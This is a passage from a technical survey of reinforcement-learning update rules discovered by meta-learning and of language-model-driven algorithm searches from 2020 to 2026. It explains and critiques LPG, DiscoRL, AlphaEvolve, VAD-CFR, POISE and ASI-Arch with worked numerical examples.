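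## Reinforcement-learning rules found by meta-learning, 2020 to 2026

An optimiser such as VeLO or Lion sets how far to move each parameter, given a gradient. In reinforcement learning, one must first decide what to take the gradient of. An agent (the system that learns) observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. Nobody tells it which action was right, and the reward for a good move may arrive hundreds of steps later. People have invented many rules for turning this experience into changes to the agent's parameters, and since 2020 several groups have tried to find such rules by computer.

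The agent tries to maximise its return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the r's are the rewards and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Most rules also use a value function, which estimates the return the agent will get from a state, or from taking a particular action there.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects these estimates without waiting for the end of the game. Suppose an agent values an action at 2. It takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where it values the best action at 5. With γ = 0.9, the first estimate should have been closer to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The error is 3.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the agent raises its estimate from 2 to 2.35. The 5 in this calculation is also one of the agent's estimates, and researchers call using one estimate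 to correct another bootstrapping.

DQN, which DeepMind introduced for Atari games in 2013, uses TD learning to train a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Other standard methods, such as A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted.

### Learned Policy Gradient

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a machine could come up with something like a value function without being given the idea. In their method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), each agent outputs a policy π and a list y of 30 numbers, which have no meaning at first. The update rule is an LSTM with parameters η that reads 20 steps of the agent's experience backwards. For each step, it receives the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the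 probability the agent gave to the action it took, and y for the current state and the next one.

For each step the LSTM outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ. The agent's parameters θ then move in the direction

π̂ × ∇ log π(a|s) − α × ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ),

where a is the action taken in state s, KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and α sets the weight of the second term. A positive π̂ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term pulls y towards its target. Since y has no direct effect on what the agent does, it becomes useful only if the LSTM sets informative targets for it and also learns to use it when calculating later values of π̂. The benefit appears only after many updates, which makes this kind of rule hard to discover.

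The LSTM's inputs don't include the screen or the identity of the action, so it can run on any game. Oh and colleagues trained it on 15 toy environments. Most were small grids on which the agent collects objects worth +1 or −1, and the rest were chains of decisions in which the first action determines a reward given only at the end. LPG outperformed A2C on most of these environments. A variant that was given an ordinary value function and learned only how to update the policy did much worse.

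To find out what y represented, Oh and colleagues trained a small network to calculate true values from it. This worked almost as well as calculating them from TD estimates at γ = 0.995, where rewards a couple of hundred steps away still count. It also worked for discount factors down to 0.9, where only about the next ten steps matter much. A single TD estimate doesn't contain enough information to recover values across this range, so the rule had learned a richer version of the value function.

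Agents trained with LPG exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games, although Atari is far more complex than the toy environments used to train LPG. Overall, LPG still performed worse than A2C. Its Atari results improved quickly as the number of toy environments grew, and the chain environments with delayed rewards were especially helpful.

Besides the environments, people supplied the outer loop, which used a standard policy gradient and several added penalties. Training tended to be unstable without these penalties. People also had to choose the learning rate and α by hand for each new kind of environment. Oh and colleagues suggested that if the approach succeeded, researchers might stop writing algorithms and instead build sets of environments from which good algorithms would emerge.

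### Evolving a loss function

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues at Google searched for a formula that people could read. Their candidates were loss functions for an agent like DQN, written as graphs of up to 20 operations, such as adding, taking a logarithm, applying a neural network or finding the largest number in a list. They used the same kind of evolutionary search as AutoML-Zero. Each candidate first had to pass a quick test, training an agent to balance a pole on a cart, and those that failed were dropped. About 70% of the proposed programs were equivalent to earlier ones. A search covered roughly 20,000 programs and took about three days on 300 processors.

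Starting from random programs, the search rediscovered the TD loss that DQN uses,

L = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ × max Q′(s′, a′)))²,

where Q is the estimated value of an action, Q′ is a slightly older copy of the same network, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. It did so when the score came from two tasks, balancing the pole and landing a spacecraft. With only the pole, it found the same formula without γ. Balancing a pole evidently doesn't require discounting, so nothing in the score favoured it.

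Rediscovering the DQN loss was a relatively short step, because Co-Reyes and colleagues had already supplied the value network, its older copy, the memory of past experience and the method of exploring. Given these parts, the whole loss can be written with seven nodes. Steven Byrnes has since discussed the rediscovery in the debate over forecasts of AGI.

New formulas came from searches that started with DQN's loss instead of random programs, which also raised the final training score by 40%. One of them, DQNReg, adds a single term:

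L = 0.1 × Q(s, a) + δ²,

where δ is the estimate minus its target. To see what the extra term does, set the slope of L with respect to Q to zero, holding the target fixed. This gives 0.1 + 2δ = 0, so δ = −0.05, and each estimate settles slightly below its target. Targets contain other estimates, so in a task without an end the shortfall can build up to 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 for γ = 0.9 and 5 for γ = 0.99. Co-Reyes and colleagues did find that DQNReg's estimates stayed well below the true values.

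A low estimate can be useful because DQN's estimates tend to be too high. If two actions are both worth 5 and the agent estimates them at 4 and 6, taking the maximum gives 6. Researchers already knew about this problem and were designing similar remedies by hand. DQNReg matched or beat DQN on nearly all the small tasks and on the four Atari games reported, scoring 65,516 on Road Runner against DQN's 39,544. Four games is a small sample, and the scores for the older methods came from other papers.

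Neither project produced a rule that could replace the best human-designed ones. *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, from 2022, noted that searches with little built-in structure had not yet outperformed hand-crafted algorithms. It instead learned only one part of a PPO-like method, the penalty on large changes to the policy. The researchers then studied the learned network and wrote their own formula based on it.

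### DiscoRL

Junhyuk Oh and his colleagues at DeepMind returned to LPG's approach with harder environments and far more computation. They described the resulting method, DiscoRL, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

Each agent outputs its policy π and two kinds of prediction with no preset meaning: a list y(s) for the current state and a list z(s, a) for each action available in it. These have the same form as state-value and action-value functions. The agent also makes two predictions whose meanings people fixed in advance: an ordinary action value, q, and its policy at the next step.

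The update rule is again a neural network, the meta-network, with parameters η. It reads the agent's recent rewards, policy and predictions, and outputs targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then reduces the loss

L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux,

where D measures the difference between a target and the agent's output, and L_aux is a hand-designed loss for the two predictions with fixed meanings. The meta-network also has a memory that lasts for the agent's whole life, so the same experience can lead to different updates early and late in training.

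The outer loop looks for the η that maximises

J(η) = E[J(θ)],

where J(θ) is the expected return of an agent with parameters θ, and E averages over the environments and over agents that have learned with the rule. To improve η, the computer estimates the meta-gradient,

∇J(η) ≈ E[(∂θ/∂η) × ∇J(θ)].

The first factor is how the agent's parameters would have differed under a slightly different rule. Since η influenced every update the agent made, the calculation has to pass back through those updates. The second factor is how the return would change if the agent's parameters changed, which a standard actor-critic method (one that learns a policy and a value function together) estimates.

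For example, if the agent has one parameter, θ, and the rule has one, η, the rule might set a target of 2η and each update might move θ halfway to it. Starting from θ = 0, the first update gives θ = η and the second gives θ = 0.5η + η = 1.5η. If the return rises by 3 for each unit of θ, it rises by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for each unit of η, so the outer loop increases η. DiscoRL does this calculation for large networks and many updates, which uses a lot of memory. It therefore backpropagates through only a window of recent updates, and the team had to develop several new techniques to make even that feasible.

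The first rule, Disco57, came from agents playing the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. The benchmark scales scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, which is the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This was higher than any published human-designed rule had reached, including MuZero's, and Disco57 needed much less computing time than MuZero.

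The outer loop had trained the rule on these Atari games, so the score on them doesn't show that the rule is generally better. The comparison is still partly fair, because people had spent a decade developing their own rules on the same games. The results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence of general improvement. With the rule frozen, Disco57 outperformed all published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. Its score on the dungeon game NetHack would have placed third in a 2021 competition, and it didn't use the game-specific knowledge that the leading entries used.

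Oh and colleagues then added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks called DMLab-30 to the training set, for a total of 103 environments. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as the earlier rule on Atari and better elsewhere. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, though it had trained on neither.

Discovering Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours, a small fraction of the compute VeLO had needed. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three normal single-agent Atari experiments, and a person developing a rule by hand would probably run many more.

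The discovery environments made a large difference. Performance on ProcGen rose with the number of Atari games used for discovery, and a rule discovered on 57 grid worlds instead of the 57 Atari games did much worse on Atari. This is consistent with smaller-scale evidence from LPG.

The predictions y and z contain information about large rewards in the near future and about how uncertain the policy will be. The policy and the action values capture these less well. The rule also bootstraps, since changing the predictions for later states changes the targets for earlier ones. Removing y and z from the search space made the discovered rule considerably weaker.

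The 2025 rule also performed worse when the researchers removed the ordinary action value. LPG's main claim in 2020 was that a machine could do without a hand-designed value function, so the project deliberately left one out. The much stronger 2025 rule included one, trained with a human-designed TD method, although the machine's contribution to performance had also grown a great deal.

### Tests by other researchers

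DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so other people can test the rule. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined the rule's long-term memory on small tasks. In Catch, where a paddle has to catch a falling ball, the rule still worked when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, the rule failed for factors below 1. Part of the rule's robustness therefore comes from adjusting to each agent's history, which a fixed formula such as DQN's loss doesn't do.

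Disco103's results against DQN were mixed. It scored 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 on a continuous version of Catch, but 0.73 to DQN's 0.96 on a tracking task. Luo also reversed the controls of Catch during training to see how well each method recovered. DQN was slightly ahead when both methods stored the same amount of past experience. Disco103's much larger lead in an earlier comparison had come from the size of the replay buffer, a setting that people choose.

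Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on pairs of agents that learn together, a setting absent from its training. In a cooperative cooking game, a multi-agent version of PPO scored 18.5 with its training partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation task, Disco103's team improved even though the agent itself became slightly worse with its original partner, because the partner's learning hid the decline. Luo and Li present these findings as laws, which is too strong for a preprint on a few small simulations. But the findings do suggest that success across 103 single-agent environments only roughly predicts performance outside them.

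### How much the search space contributed

Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher at Lila Sciences and Oxford, assessed DiscoRL in the *Nature* commentary *AI that develops its own algorithms* (2025). He considered it an impressive step, particularly because the rule worked on unfamiliar tasks. But he thought the main conceptual advance was the human-designed search space, which was large enough to contain new and better rules, yet restricted and smooth enough for a meta-gradient to find them. In his view, this space effectively rules out truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning, since expanding it would take new human insights.

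MuZero plans each move with a search tree. DiscoRL could not discover this method, however many games its outer loop used, because its meta-network can only set targets for an agent's outputs, and the agent then acts directly on its policy.

Lehman also argued that a method that takes the reward as given cannot address some of the hardest problems in reinforcement learning, which concern the reward itself. One example is how to reward a chatbot for being helpful without encouraging flattery. He doubted that a long series of small improvements, each following the local slope, would lead to unlimited innovation, and thought that language models that write code, or evolutionary methods, might explore more widely. The DiscoRL experiments don't test these predictions.

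Oh and colleagues are more optimistic. They wrote in *Nature* that the algorithms required for advanced AI may soon come from agents' experience instead of human designers. The project's web page is slightly more cautious, proposing that automated methods that improve with data and computation may lead the design of such algorithms in the future. Their best evidence is the improvement with more environments, because it means a rule can get better without anyone having a new idea about update rules.

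The two positions are partly compatible. Lehman also expected AI to play a growing role in designing AI algorithms, and Oh and colleagues did not claim to have removed people from the process. They differ over how far the trend will go. If performance keeps rising inside the present search space, the limits of that space may not matter for a long time. If performance levels off, someone will have to change the space, as DiscoRL's designers did when they went beyond LPG. The published experiments cover at most 103 environments and can't show which will happen.

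### Comparing ways to find a rule

The meta-gradient is only one way to search for learning rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same problems. They trained neural rules directly, mostly with random parameter changes like those used for VeLO. They also distilled learned rules into a second network or a short formula, and used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to generate rules as code, then generate new ones based on the results.

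| Method | Extra experience needed | Readability | Handles complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rule trained directly | High | Bad | Best |
| Copy into a network of the same size | None | Bad | Good |
| Copy into a formula | None | Medium | Bad |
| Proposals by a language model | Low | Good | Medium |

The best method depended on which part of the algorithm was being learned. For PPO's penalty on large policy changes, the language model's formulas did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which people had designed to work on a wide range of tasks. For a simple optimiser with eight inputs, the language model did far better than the other methods on all tasks, helped by learning rates that the researchers had tuned separately for each environment.

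The language model failed badly on a more complicated optimiser called OPEN, which also receives information such as how far training has progressed and whether parts of the network have stopped responding. Many of the model's proposals produced errors, even though the prompt explained every input. Fitting a formula also failed, and only neural rules made good use of the extra information. With a version of OPEN that has a memory, the language model beat the neural rule on new tasks, but the rule it proposed was very close to Adam.

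Goldie and colleagues could not use the language model on LPG because the method needs a working algorithm to start from, and no human-designed rule has a suitable form. The language model therefore depended heavily on existing human work, and people still had to choose the inputs for the neural rules. The results also contradict the suggestion from Lion's developers that formulas should generalise better than networks. Copying a learned rule into a formula rarely improved it, while copying it into a network of the same size sometimes did.

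Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because the experiments were expensive, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also used a language model much less capable than those of late 2026. Newer projects such as *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) and *RLDISCOVER* (2026) search over much larger pieces of code.

### Random games instead of human-made ones

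DiscoRL's training environments were mostly video games that people had designed to be interesting and learnable. In *GREMLIN*, the independent researcher Gaspard (2026) tested whether random neural networks could replace these games, which would give the outer loop an unlimited supply of environments. Gaspard used DiscoRL's method with much smaller agents.

The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers, and the agent has 128 steps, with four possible actions. A network with random weights calculates the next state from the current state and the action. The reward has two equal parts. One penalises the agent whenever its action differs from the one a second random network outputs, and the other is a third random network's score for the next state.

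Many such games would be useless for learning, so Gaspard kept only those in which a close relative of DQN learned to beat both the best constant action and the best repeating pattern of actions. Sixteen of these games became the training set. The weights were random, but a person had designed the form of the games, the reward and the filter.

The resulting rule did better on all 26 test games than the same network before training. The games were the 16 used in training, four held-out random games and six made by people. DQN had a higher average than GREMLIN on 25 of them. On the random games, GREMLIN usually closed most of the gap between random play and DQN, and on the four held-out games it closed 96% of it. The human-made games were harder for it. The table gives average scores over five agents, each with 4 million decisions.

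| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 also scored lower than DQN on four of the six. The agents were small, read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and trained on far less experience than those in DeepMind's tests, so these figures don't contradict the *Nature* results. They do show that the best known rule under one set of conditions can be unremarkable under another.

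Very little can be concluded from GREMLIN's 26 wins, because they were over an untrained, and therefore random, rule. On the generated games, agents using the untrained rule did no better than choosing actions at random, so almost any useful learning would beat it. All 26 comparisons also test the same discovered rule, from a single discovery run, and a second run might have failed. Luck mattered a good deal even with this rule. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34.

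The run was also small, using about 225 million steps of experience (less than 1% of what Disco57 needed) and 616 GPU-hours. Gaspard acknowledges that more training might close the gap to DQN, or that the rule might stop improving before it gets there. He also lacked the resources to test which of his design choices mattered, or to run the same method with the same budget on hand-made tasks that need little compute. Without that second comparison, nobody knows whether random games are a better source of learning rules than the grid worlds of 2020.

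## Language models that write and test new algorithms, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, several groups replaced the random mutations used in AutoML-Zero and in the search that found Lion with edits written by a language model, and kept the rest of the loop much the same. A database holds a population of programs and their scores. A controlling program picks some of the better ones, puts their code into a prompt and asks the model for an improved version. An evaluator runs the new program, and the database keeps it if it scores well.

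The toy problem with three update rules can show one generation of this process. In each of its two tasks, a rule had three steps to move one parameter, w, to its best value of 4. Rule A, which subtracts 0.1 × g, had the lowest average loss, 2.10, so the controlling program shows the model rule A and its score. The model might suggest keeping the first step, then estimating the curvature by dividing the change in g by the change in w, and subtracting g divided by that estimate at each later step.

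The evaluator runs the new rule. On the first task, g starts at −8, and the first step takes w from 0 to 0.8, where g is −6.4. The estimated curvature is 1.6/0.8 = 2, so the second step adds 6.4/2 = 3.2 and w reaches 4. On the second task, g goes from −32 to −6.4 as w goes from 0 to 3.2, so the estimated curvature is 8 and the second step again takes w to 4. The average loss is zero, so the new rule ranks first in the database.

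Any program can now be a candidate, not just the original three. But the new rule would divide zero by zero on a fourth step, because the third step leaves w at 4. The evaluator doesn't detect this bug because it always stops after three steps, so it gives the program a perfect score.

### What the language model contributes

Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce that edit. The program has to store two old values, subtract twice and divide twice, all in the right places, and most half-finished versions score worse than rule A. A language model can write the whole edit in one attempt because it is the secant method, which appears in numerical computing textbooks and in a lot of public code.

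Random mutation is even harder to use in reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* points out that an update rule there is a complete training procedure whose parts depend on each other, so a small random change usually breaks it. A language model can rewrite one part and adjust the rest to match.

Training a language model on human code and papers gives the search an inductive bias towards programs that people would write. Lisp had much the same effect in AM, where small changes to a definition tended to produce another sensible piece of mathematics. The bias is a human contribution even when nobody edits the code during the search, because people worked out the methods that the model draws on. Its drawback is that it pulls the search towards what people already know.

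### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind published in December 2023, was the first well-known system of this kind. One of its problems was to find the largest set of points, on a grid with three values in each dimension, with no three on a line. The researchers wrote a program that adds points one at a time, and the language model wrote only the function that decides which point to try next. In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. A computer can check such a set exactly, so a wrong answer can't score well.

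In 2024 Chris Lu, Samuel Holt and colleagues applied the idea to a learning rule. Their target was the loss for training a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. GPT-4 proposed about a hundred loss functions, seeing the results of earlier ones each time, and the team called the best one DiscoPOP. The standard human-designed loss, DPO, is ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer since training began. It falls steadily as x rises. DiscoPOP switches smoothly from this formula to e⁻ˣ as x passes through zero, which has an odd effect:

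| x | −0.12 | 0 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| DiscoPOP loss | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Training starts at x = 0, so DiscoPOP at first pushes the model slightly away from the preferred answer. It still performed about as well as DPO or better in its developers' tests, and they had only tentative explanations.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, could edit whole programs instead of a single function. Its most famous result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49. Repeatedly splitting larger matrices into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks compounds the saving. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88. However, numerical software rarely uses such methods,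 because they need extra additions and lose some precision.

The savings at Google were more practical. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on automated design, reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one low-level routine in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time. The essay also reports that AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity through a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. These savings are valuable for a company of Google's size, but they make existing training cheaper without changing how the model learns. A 1% gain is also very small compared with overall algorithmic progress of "several times a year".

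### Learning to play games with hidden cards

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, applied AlphaEvolve to a learning algorithm itself. They wanted better ways to solve games such as poker, in which players can't see all the cards. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They measured success by exploitability, which is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply and is zero at an equilibrium.

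Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) reaches low exploitability by playing against itself. For every situation, it keeps a running total of each action's regret, meaning how much better that action would have done than the strategy it used. In the next round, it ignores actions with negative totals and plays the others in proportion to their totals. If the totals are −3 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, it never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time. It outputs an average of the strategies from all rounds.

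The search started from CFR+, a human-designed version from 2014 that resets negative regret totals to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro could rewrite the three functions that add up regrets, turn them into a strategy and average the strategies. The evaluator ran each candidate for 1,000 rounds on four small games and measured exploitability.

The winning program, VAD-CFR, made five main changes:

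- It forgets negative regrets quickly and positive ones slowly.
- It predicts the next round by counting part of the latest regret again, and it favours the leading action more strongly.
- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average.
- It tracks how much the regrets fluctuate and adjusts its forgetting to match.
- It boosts new regrets before adding them to the totals.

VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games when compared with other algorithms, including several recent human-designed versions of CFR. It ranked in the top three in the rest. The 18 games included the four used in the search and 14 others.

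Li and colleagues then removed parts of the program to see which mattered. The table shows their logarithmic scores converted to typical factors, where 2× means twice the exploitability of the full program.

| Removed from VAD-CFR | Four games used in the search | 14 other games |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of fluctuations | 7× | 1.07× |
| Boost to new regrets | 9× | 1.6× |
| Prediction | 11 million× | 8× |
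| Uneven forgetting | 16,000× | 12× |
| 500-round delay | 180,000× | 100× |
| Everything except the last three | 6× | 0.76× |

The factors in the middle column are so large because the full program came extremely close to equilibrium on the games used to select it. The last row shows WOP-CFR, a simpler algorithm that the researchers distilled from VAD-CFR by hand. It did six times worse than the full program on the original four games and about a quarter better on the others, so the extra components had mostly fitted the program to the games used to select it.

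In round t, WOP-CFR multiplies each positive regret total by t¹·⁵/(t¹·⁵ + 1) and each negative total by t⁻⁰·¹/(t⁻⁰·¹ + 1) before adding the new regret. Around round 100, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value per round and a negative one keeps 39%, which leaves less than 1% after five rounds. An action that did badly early on can therefore return quickly. For the prediction, the rule adds the latest regret again with a weight of 1/(1 + t/100), which is one half in round 100. Suppose the totals are still 2 for calling and 6 for raising, but the latest round contributed +4 and −4. The predicted totals are then both about 4, so the rule plays the two actions equally often. The rule also raises the predicted totals to the power 1.5, which gives an action with a clear lead a larger share of play.

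The 500-round delay resembles the bug in the toy example. It suits an evaluator that stops after 1,000 rounds, but a run of 400 rounds would have no average strategy to return.

The results on other games deserve some caution. Ten or so games are a reasonable test, but many were larger versions of the ones used in the search, such as poker with an extra player. The researchers had also seen results on those 14 games before presenting the simpler algorithm, so the games were no longer strictly unseen. Everything came from a single AlphaEvolve run, and the scoring method limited the researchers to fairly small games. Li and colleagues conclude that such a search works best as a source of proposals for people to test and simplify. A second search, on a method that builds up a pool of strategies, followed the same pattern, with the hand-simplified version having about 13% lower exploitability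 on the other games than AlphaEvolve's program.

### Rules for training language models

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common reinforcement-learning rule for training language models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to a question, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO turns each reward into a weight by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.65 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.38 and becomes less likely.

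Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, used a system called POISE to look for improvements to GRPO. POISE stores each candidate's code, results and a written analysis of why it did well or badly. Gemini 3 Pro reads these records before proposing the next candidate. POISE tested GRPO and 63 variants by using each to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 mathematics problems. The best variant changed how GRPO scales rare successes and added a mask based on whether answers are valid. It raised a weighted average over six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5. On AIME25, a set of competition problems from 2025, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%.

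The AIME25 gain amounts to only five problems, since the model went from solving 8 of the 30 to solving 13. AIME25 counts for a fifth of the weighted average, and those five problems account for more than 70% of the overall improvement. Scores on two of the other five tests fell slightly.

POISE also chose its winner by the same weighted average that the paper reports. If 63 algorithms were equally good and their scores varied by luck with a standard deviation of about one point, the best would score about 2.3 points above their average, so some of the 4.6 points is probably luck. Testing the winner on new problems, with several new training runs, would show how much.

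### A search that banned familiar rules

A language model asked for a reinforcement-learning algorithm will tend to write a version of one it has read about. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* describes an attempt to prevent this, built on REvolve, an earlier system for evolving reward functions. The search prohibited three standard building blocks: temporal-difference errors, bootstrapped values and actor-critic designs. Without the ban, a good score would be little evidence that the model could find anything beyond the algorithms it had read about.

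Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote candidate rules in separate runs. The model sometimes rewrote one whole component of a rule and sometimes combined two rules. The search favored pairs that scored well but had different code. The evaluator scored each candidate by training agents on five control tasks, with five random starts for each. Ten generations took about 300 hours on four GPUs. GPT-5.2's best rules scored 0.65 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude's scored only 0.37 and 0.47, so the researchers left Claude's out of the final tests.

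They then had the language model suggest a range for each constant in GPT-5.2's two winning rules, searched those ranges and tested the rules on ten tasks. The scores below are from the best point in each training run, and higher is better.

| Task | Used in the search | Best human-designed rule | First evolved rule | Second evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −106 | −109 |
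| Acrobot | Yes | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Reacher | No | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The evolved rules won by a wide margin on Swimmer but lost heavily on the two running tasks. Scoring them at their best point in training also overstates how well they did, because their performance often fell again before training ended.

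Both rules learn to predict what the environment will do and use those predictions to plan a few steps ahead. The first trains the policy to copy its plans, much as AlphaGo Zero trained its network to match the choices of its search. DiscoRL's search space could not express planning, so writing whole programs allowed a wider range of rules. It didn't produce a new principle, though, and the researchers describe the rules as new combinations of known mechanisms.

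In a follow-up experiment, they put a standard value estimate back into the first rule. Its results varied less between runs, but its best scores fell on all three tasks they tried (from 241 to 195 on a lunar landing task, for example), so the ban had not simply made the search less effective.

### ASI-Arch

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues applied the same loop to architectures. They worked on linear attention, a family of cheaper alternatives to the Transformer. Instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, a linear-attention model stores what it has read in a matrix S of fixed size. Their starting point, DeltaNet, updates this memory with

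S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ,

where k is a key computed from the current token, v is the value to store under it, and β sets the size of the change. Sk is what the memory currently returns for that key. If the memory returns 2 where it should return 5, β is 0.5 and the key has length 1, the memory will return 3.5 afterwards. This is the delta rule of 1960, which Chalmers' search had rediscovered in 1990.

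The system, ASI-Arch, gives language models three jobs: proposing and coding a design, training it and fixing any errors, and analysing the results. It also has about 150 notes that the team drew from 100 papers on the subject. It tested designs in stages:

1. It ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed its other checks.
2. It retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, and 105 of them did better than the existing designs.
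3. It trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on further benchmarks.

The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Its best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, while Mamba2, a strong human-designed alternative, beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

| Model | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
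| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

Most of the gain comes from the tests that ASI-Arch had used to choose its designs. On the six new tests, the best design led DeltaNet by only 0.25 points, and the five designs together led by 0.29. Differences this small are hard to interpret because scores on single tests vary by much more. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, did 0.58 points worse than DeltaNet on these six tests, mostly because it scored 54.0 instead of 60.6 on one test of yes/no questions. "Nearly three times the gain of Mamba2" is therefore a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers.

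The new designs also used 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly, so DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text in the same time. The comparison instead used the same amount of text for every model, 15 billion tokens. That is about 12 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule, and developers now train small models on far more than that. Nobody can tell from these runs whether the advantage would hold in a large model.

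Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each design's ideas came from. Among the 105 selected designs, it attributed 48.6% of the ideas to the human literature, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to original invention. It classed a larger share of the ideas in the rejected designs as original. The top five designs all use the familiar technique of combining several processing routes and learning how much to use each one. The total of 105 is a poor measure of progress because it counts every design that passed a fixed bar, and a search can keep adding variations on a good design without improving on the best.

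The team's later experiments strengthen some of their claims. Rules drawn from the DeltaNet designs raised the average scores of three other families by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. The team also had GPT-5.5, instead of a person, prepare the notes summarising the human-written literature. In a shorter search, its notes led to a best score of 2.55, compared with 2.52 and 2.43 in two runs with the human-made notes.

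*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version of the system, which also searches for ways to select training data and for variants of GRPO. Its architecture result is the same 105 designs, so it is not a replication. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, Weixian Xu, the lead author of both papers, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that people always propose the initial purpose and core ideas.

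By October 2026, researchers were running such searches with far fewer but larger trials. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses 16 agents based on GPT-6 Astra, which share a budget of 80 attempts. They test each design with about 150 million parameters instead of 20 million and start from GDN2, a more recent human design than DeltaNet.

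### Testing on tasks the search has not seen

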